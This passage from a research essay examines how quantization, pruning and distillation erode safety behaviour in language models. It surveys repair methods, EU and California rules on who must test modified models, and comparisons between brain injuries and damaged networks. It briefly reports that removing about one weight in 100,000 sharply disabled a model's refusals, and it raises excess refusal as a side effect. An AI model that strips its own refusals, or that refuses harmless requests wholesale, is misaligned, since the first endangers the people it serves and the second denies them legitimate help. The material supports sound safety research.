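A copy that gives four times as many safe answers in Korean as the original is a very different model, not just one that has kept its safety behavior. The researchers' safety tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the copy might simply be refusing more requests of every kind. The researchers also counted unreadable answers separately, so part of the increase could come from clearer writing.

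Protecting 60% of the weights gives up most of the memory savings from compression. The average weight takes 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits, which saves 30% of the memory instead of 75%. Protecting only 20% saves 60%. That version still gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one test, but its score on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

Pruning can spare particular parts of a network in a similar way. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adds a check to a method that decides which parts to skip while the model runs. The check compares the model's activity with records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity looks more like the harmful kind, the method keeps the parts that are most active on harmful prompts. With 30% pruning, Llama 2 7B refused 57% of the time, up from 38% with the ordinary method,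 but it still handled only 74% of prompts as the unpruned model did.

### Repairing a damaged model

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repaired models after quantization. They gave the original and the compressed copy the same prompts, then trained the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own. To limit side effects, they changed only the weights that seemed most important for safety. The table shows the results for a 4-bit Llama 2 7B.

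| Share of weights open to change | Harmful requests that succeeded | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The repair worked well and cost little, though the original model had answered only 0.3% of the requests. The 42.2% rate is almost the same as that of a copy made with QLoRA, which both rounds and fine-tunes a model, so rounding probably did not cause the whole loss.

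A developer can also repair a model while quantizing it. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) started with models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning. They used the model from before fine-tuning to find a boundary between its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. Then, while rounding the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, they adjusted the rounding so that activity on harmful requests moved back to the correct side of the boundary and activity on harmless ones stayed put.

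The repair cut the rate of harmful answers from 44% to 9% in a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on data that was one-tenth harmful. It lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by only half a point and took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The rate of harmful answers fell further in Gemma 2 9B, from 67% to 4%, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 60% to 6%.

All these methods mainly target harmful requests, and Al Hakim's also targets stereotypes. They may not help a model like the one trained on insecure code, which mostly still refused openly harmful requests. Because a repair is also a modification, the repaired model needs the same paired check, against both the original and the damaged copy, with particular attention to excess refusal.

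### Who has to do the testing?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. According to the passage PYMNTS quotes, this happens only if there is "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

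The usual measure is the computing power used for the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, and the Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is instead a third of 10²³ operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

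Compression uses far less compute than the fallback threshold. The 26-minute method above used an Nvidia A100, which can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ in 26 minutes. The threshold is nearly 70,000 times higher. A distilled student, however, might count as a new model if its training was large enough.

*Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, calls the compute threshold an "indicative criterion", so one could argue that a change that used little compute but greatly increased systemic risk should also count. Even then, the modifier's duties would cover only the modification. Orrick also explains that the original developer's own changes never create a new model, because they are part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that compresses its own model therefore remains responsible for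 it, while a volunteer who uploads a 4-bit copy of someone else's model will almost never become a provider. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, which did not change who counts as a provider.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase but requires large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide, so a company could reasonably conclude that a 4-bit copy doesn't qualify. The required risk assessments are about catastrophes, such as the deaths of more than 50 people, and would not cover a gradual loss of honesty or fairness. The 8-billion-parameter Llama used in many of these experiments was trained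 with less than a hundredth of the compute needed for the law to apply.

Developers have said little about testing the exact version they serve. In its 2024 report on o1, OpenAI warned that scores in production might differ depending on final settings and other factors. In September 2025, Anthropic promised to evaluate its production systems continuously, but only for quality, after three faults had degraded Claude's answers. One of those faults involved a mismatch in numerical precision.

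Ferrara proposes that every evaluation should state the precision and configuration of the model tested. Users could then at least tell when a safety report describes a different file from the one they are running. Whoever makes the build is best placed to run the paired check, since they have both files. If each model answers 400 questions five times, at 300 tokens an answer, the check generates 1.2 million tokens. One modern chip can generate 1,000 tokens a second with a small model, so this would take 20 minutes. The original developer could make the check easier by publishing its test questions and the original model's answers.

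## How good a guide are brain injuries to damaged networks?

Brain injuries are useful for deciding what to look for in a damaged model, but poor for predicting the results. Researchers have compared injured brains with damaged networks since the 1980s, when they began damaging small artificial networks to explain patients' symptoms. Those networks were far simpler than a language model, but a researcher could damage one, restore it and then damage it somewhere else, which is impossible with a patient.

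### Damaging networks to explain patients

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, may read "river" as "ocean", which has a related meaning, or "scandal" as "sandals", which looks similar. Nearly all these patients make both kinds of error, which would be hard to explain if each kind came from damage to a different part of the brain.

In 1991 Hinton and Shallice reproduced this mixture of errors in a single network, which *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes in detail. The network had 28 units for letters, 40 intermediate units and 68 units for features of meaning, such as having legs. Another 60 "clean-up" units pulled an approximate meaning towards the nearest real one. After the network had learned 40 words, Hinton and Shallice removed some of its units or connections, or added random noise to its weights. Damage almost anywhere caused both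 kinds of error, such as reading "cat" as "dog" or as "cot", more often than chance would predict.

Many failures were near misses. When Hinton and Shallice cut every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network got 40% of words right. But in 92% of the remaining cases, its output was closest to the correct category, such as animals, compared with 20% for guessing. The 4-bit language models that no longer gave a fact as their top answer, but kept it among their top candidates, failed in a similar way.

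In *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, Farah and McClelland (1991) tried to explain why some patients lose their knowledge of living things. One such patient could identify only 6% of pictures of living things but 90% of pictures of objects. Farah and McClelland built a network with no part reserved for facts about living things, although damage to such a part of the brain would be the obvious explanation. The network had 60 visual units, for what things look like, and 20 functional units, for what they do or are for. Living things relied mostly on the visual units, because students who marked up dictionary definitions had found nearly eight visual descriptions of living things for every functional one, compared with 1.4 for objects.

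The table shows how often the network matched names and pictures correctly as Farah and McClelland destroyed more of its visual units.

| Visual units destroyed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 100% | 98% | 86% | 70% | 22% | 5% |
| Objects | 100% | 97% | 91% | 88% | 80% | 73% |

Destroying the functional units had the opposite effect, with objects falling to 73% and living things staying at 100%. Damage could therefore impair one category more than the other, even though the network had no separate store for either.

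Damage to the network's visual units also weakened its functional knowledge of living things, although the functional units were intact. Units in this kind of network help keep one another active, and the few functional units for a living thing could not stay fully active without the many visual ones. Damage to one part of a language model might likewise impair a disposition that depends mainly on another part.

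### Why large networks degrade gracefully

In a large network, each output is the sum of many small contributions, so losing a few of them changes it only slightly. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, shows that if damage removes a random share *q* of the contributions, then roughly:

score after damage = (1 − *q*) × original score

Suppose an answer is correct as long as its score is at least 2.2. An answer that starts at 10 stays correct until the network has lost 78% of the contributions to its score, while one that starts at 3 fails after a 27% loss. As with decision margins, performance declines gradually if a test mixes strong and weak answers, and suddenly if most are about equally strong. It can also drop steeply when units lose each other's support, which may be why performance on living things fell from 70% to 22% in one step.

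The formula doesn't work for small networks, where removing a single unit can change an answer completely. After one lesion, Hinton and Shallice's network still read 75% of food words but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. When they trained a second network from different starting weights and damaged it in the same way, food words had no advantage. Someone who had seen only the first network might have concluded that it had a special centre for food.

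Language models are vastly larger, but size alone doesn't guarantee that every behaviour is widely distributed. Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful answers by removing about one weight in 100,000. It is reasonable to expect graceful degradation from random damage, but not from damage aimed at a particular behaviour.

Bullinaria also found that whatever a network learns earliest and practises most tends to survive damage longest. This suggests that values taught briefly in post-training may be more fragile than grammar. But Bullinaria's networks learned everything in one mixed course of training, so the results don't show whether what a network learns in a separate final stage is especially vulnerable.

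### What a dissociation can show

E.V.R.'s normal reasoning and severely impaired conduct are a single dissociation, which is weaker evidence of separate systems than a double dissociation. Two people with reading disorders, known as CAV and PW, together show a double dissociation.

| Patient | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

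Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so PW can't simply have had more of the same damage. If CAV had instead scored 90% on one kind of word and 60% on the other, and PW 20% and 40%, CAV would have been better at both. PW might then have had more of the same damage, with the two kinds of word depending on one shared resource in different ways.

Neuropsychologists traditionally took a double dissociation, such as the one between reading abstract and concrete words, as evidence of separate modules. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged this with a network that read both kinds of word. Damage to the connections leading from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete ones. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words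 had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the clean-up connections and depended less on those leading from the letters.

Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the dispute is largely about what counts as a module, since the damage was in two different places. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* goes further and presents a single-route network that still produced apparent double dissociations. With enough random lesions, a few will harm one ability far more than the other, and a few will do the reverse. Doctors make this problem worse by publishing the most striking cases. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that a double dissociation alone cannot reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence.

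### Do values have a location?

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) and Alzheimer's disease produce a double dissociation between values and memory. The dissociation appears in whole groups at memory clinics, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of selecting a few patients. It shows that values and memory depend on different brain areas to different degrees, but it doesn't show that any area contains a person's values.

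Studies of the vmPFC support this caution. Messimeris and colleagues found that damage there had only modest effects on many everyday choices, perhaps because other areas that help assess rewards can compensate. For example, people with vmPFC damage respond somewhat less vigorously to larger rewards, whereas damage to a circuit deeper in the brain can abolish the effect of reward on effort.

A double dissociation in a language model can arise without damage to different places. In Kaya's 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, the default format changed compliance more, while MXFP4 did more harm to text prediction. By the traditional logic, text prediction and compliance would belong to separate modules. But both formats round weights throughout the network, and the two copies differ mainly in their pattern of errors.

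A researcher who claims that a model's honesty depends on a particular set of weights would at least have to show that equal damage elsewhere reduces honesty less, and that restoring those weights brings it back. These results still would not show that the weights contain the value, because the model may need the rest of the network to act on it.

### Where the comparison holds

Brain injuries and damaged networks are most alike in that ordinary tests can miss important changes, as they did with E.V.R. and with Kadadekar's 4-bit Llama. That similarity is a good reason to test values directly, but it's weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since any test can miss what it doesn't measure.

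The split between knowing and doing is less clear in models. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal, they also damaged the model's knowledge of harm. They found a cleaner split in a model that recognized harm but had mostly lost the ability to produce it, which is almost the reverse of E.V.R.'s case.

Small amounts of damage can have large effects in both brains and models. But Orgad and colleagues searched the whole network for the weights that mattered most, whereas a stroke destroys neighbouring tissue, and no disease targets the brain's most important connections through such a search.

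In both brains and artificial networks, the amount of damage is a poor guide to its effects. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues note in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* that damage to both sides of the brain can be catastrophic even when equally extensive damage to one side has little effect. They found the same difference in an artificial network. A likely reason is that an undamaged side can often compensate for a damaged one.

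### Where it breaks down

Rounding changes almost every weight, while a stroke leaves most of the brain untouched. But Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen (1998) found that widespread damage to a network, like local damage, could impair one category of knowledge more than another, so this difference matters less than it seems to. In their network, the outcome depended mainly on how the features of each category were correlated.

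A more serious difference is that a brain can change after an injury, but a finished model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it. Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, distinguish rapid recovery, in which an existing system takes over, from recovery that requires learning. A damaged model can recover in the first way if it already has a backup route, but it can't recover in the second way without further training. A stored model also doesn't deteriorate, so test results for a compressed model remain informative as long as people run the same file in the same way, whereas a patient's results can be out of date within months.

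Researchers can also keep the original model and compare it with the damaged copy on every question. They can reverse the errors, as Kaya did, or make a hundred differently damaged copies. Doctors rarely have even a proper test of the patient from before the injury. If such a comparison of models contradicts what the clinical cases suggest, the comparison is much better evidence about that model.

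Finally, language models have no bodies, so they can't lose the bodily feelings that somatic markers depend on. How much this matters depends on what the vmPFC does. Messimeris and colleagues describe a different theory, in which the vmPFC puts food, money and social considerations on a common scale so a person can compare them. They also cite a gambling task in which people with vmPFC damage had normal bodily reactions to winning money, so the damage doesn't remove all such feelings.

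The scores a model gives to possible answers are loosely comparable to a common scale. Rounding adds errors to those scores and makes close choices less reliable. Damage to the vmPFC similarly makes people's preferences less consistent, but the causes may be quite different.

### The nearest clinical counterparts

| Change to a model | Nearest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Widespread disease, such as advanced Alzheimer's | It happens once and does not get worse |
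| Removing scattered weights | Widespread loss of connections | Software chooses which connections to remove |
| Removing whole layers | A stroke or surgery | The rest of the network does not adapt by itself |
| Pruning in stages with retraining | A slow-growing tumour | Developers choose what the network practises |
| Distillation | None; it is more like upbringing | The student never had the teacher's weights |
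| Fine-tuning | None; it is more like new experience | The new data can teach different values |

Even the closest matches between brain disease and network damage are rough. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) tested an earlier claim that two brain diseases differ because one is like cutting connections and the other is like adding noise to all the weights. One replication reproduced the earlier finding that noise impaired naming animals more than naming manufactured objects, while cutting connections impaired both. But with different training items, cutting connections impaired naming objects more than naming animals. In a second network, which carried out everyday sequences of actions, cutting connections and adding noise had much the same effect.

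Rounding and pruning may therefore have different effects on one value but the same effect on another, depending on how the model learned each. A tester can't predict which will happen from the name of the most similar brain disease.

### Is slow damage milder than sudden damage?

Surgeons can sometimes remove a large low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour, and the tissue around it without causing an obvious disability. A stroke that destroys less tissue may leave someone unable to speak. One explanation is that other areas gradually take over as the tumour grows. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* describes a case in which the area controlling movement had shifted backwards after a tumour slowly invaded its original location.

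Keidel, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2010), in *Solving the paradox of the equipotential and modular brain*, simulated sudden and gradual brain damage in a network that performed two tasks, each relying mainly on a different half. When they suddenly destroyed one half, its task was badly impaired and the other was almost intact. When they destroyed the same half slowly and kept training the network, the surviving half took over and performance fell only a little.

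Slow damage can still impair thinking. *Presurgical Executive Functioning in Low-Grade Glioma Patients Cannot Be Topographically Mapped* reports on 156 people awaiting surgery who were tested on attention, memory and mental control, but not on values. In the larger of its two groups, between 12% and 20% of patients scored in the impaired range, depending on the test, compared with about 7% expected among healthy people.

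There may also be a limit to how much damage a network can withstand. Saeedghalati and Abbassian (2015), in *Modeling spatio-temporal dynamics of network damage and network recovery*, removed 80 neighbouring units from a layer of 500 while the network continued to learn. Errors peaked lower when they removed the units one at a time, but even then the network coped at first and suddenly got much worse before it had lost 30 units. In another simulation, they assumed that a badly damaged network learns more slowly. That network recovered after losing 30 units gradually but not after losing them all at once.

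A person's values can deteriorate even when brain damage is gradual, as they do in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), which progresses over years. This is probably because the disease also spreads to areas that might otherwise have taken over from the damaged ones.

A language model pruned in stages could adapt only if developers trained it between stages, and it would adapt to whatever they trained it on. Keidel's network continued to train on both tasks. A model retrained on ordinary web text would train on writing but get little training in refusing harmful requests or admitting uncertainty. This may help explain why the Minitron models, which their developers pruned and then retrained, kept most of their knowledge but a much smaller share of their refusals.

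A direct test would remove the same share of weights from two copies of a model, all at once from one and in five stages from the other, and give both the same total amount of retraining. Repeating this with and without examples of the value in the retraining data would show whether spreading out the damage helps by itself or only when the retraining includes those examples.
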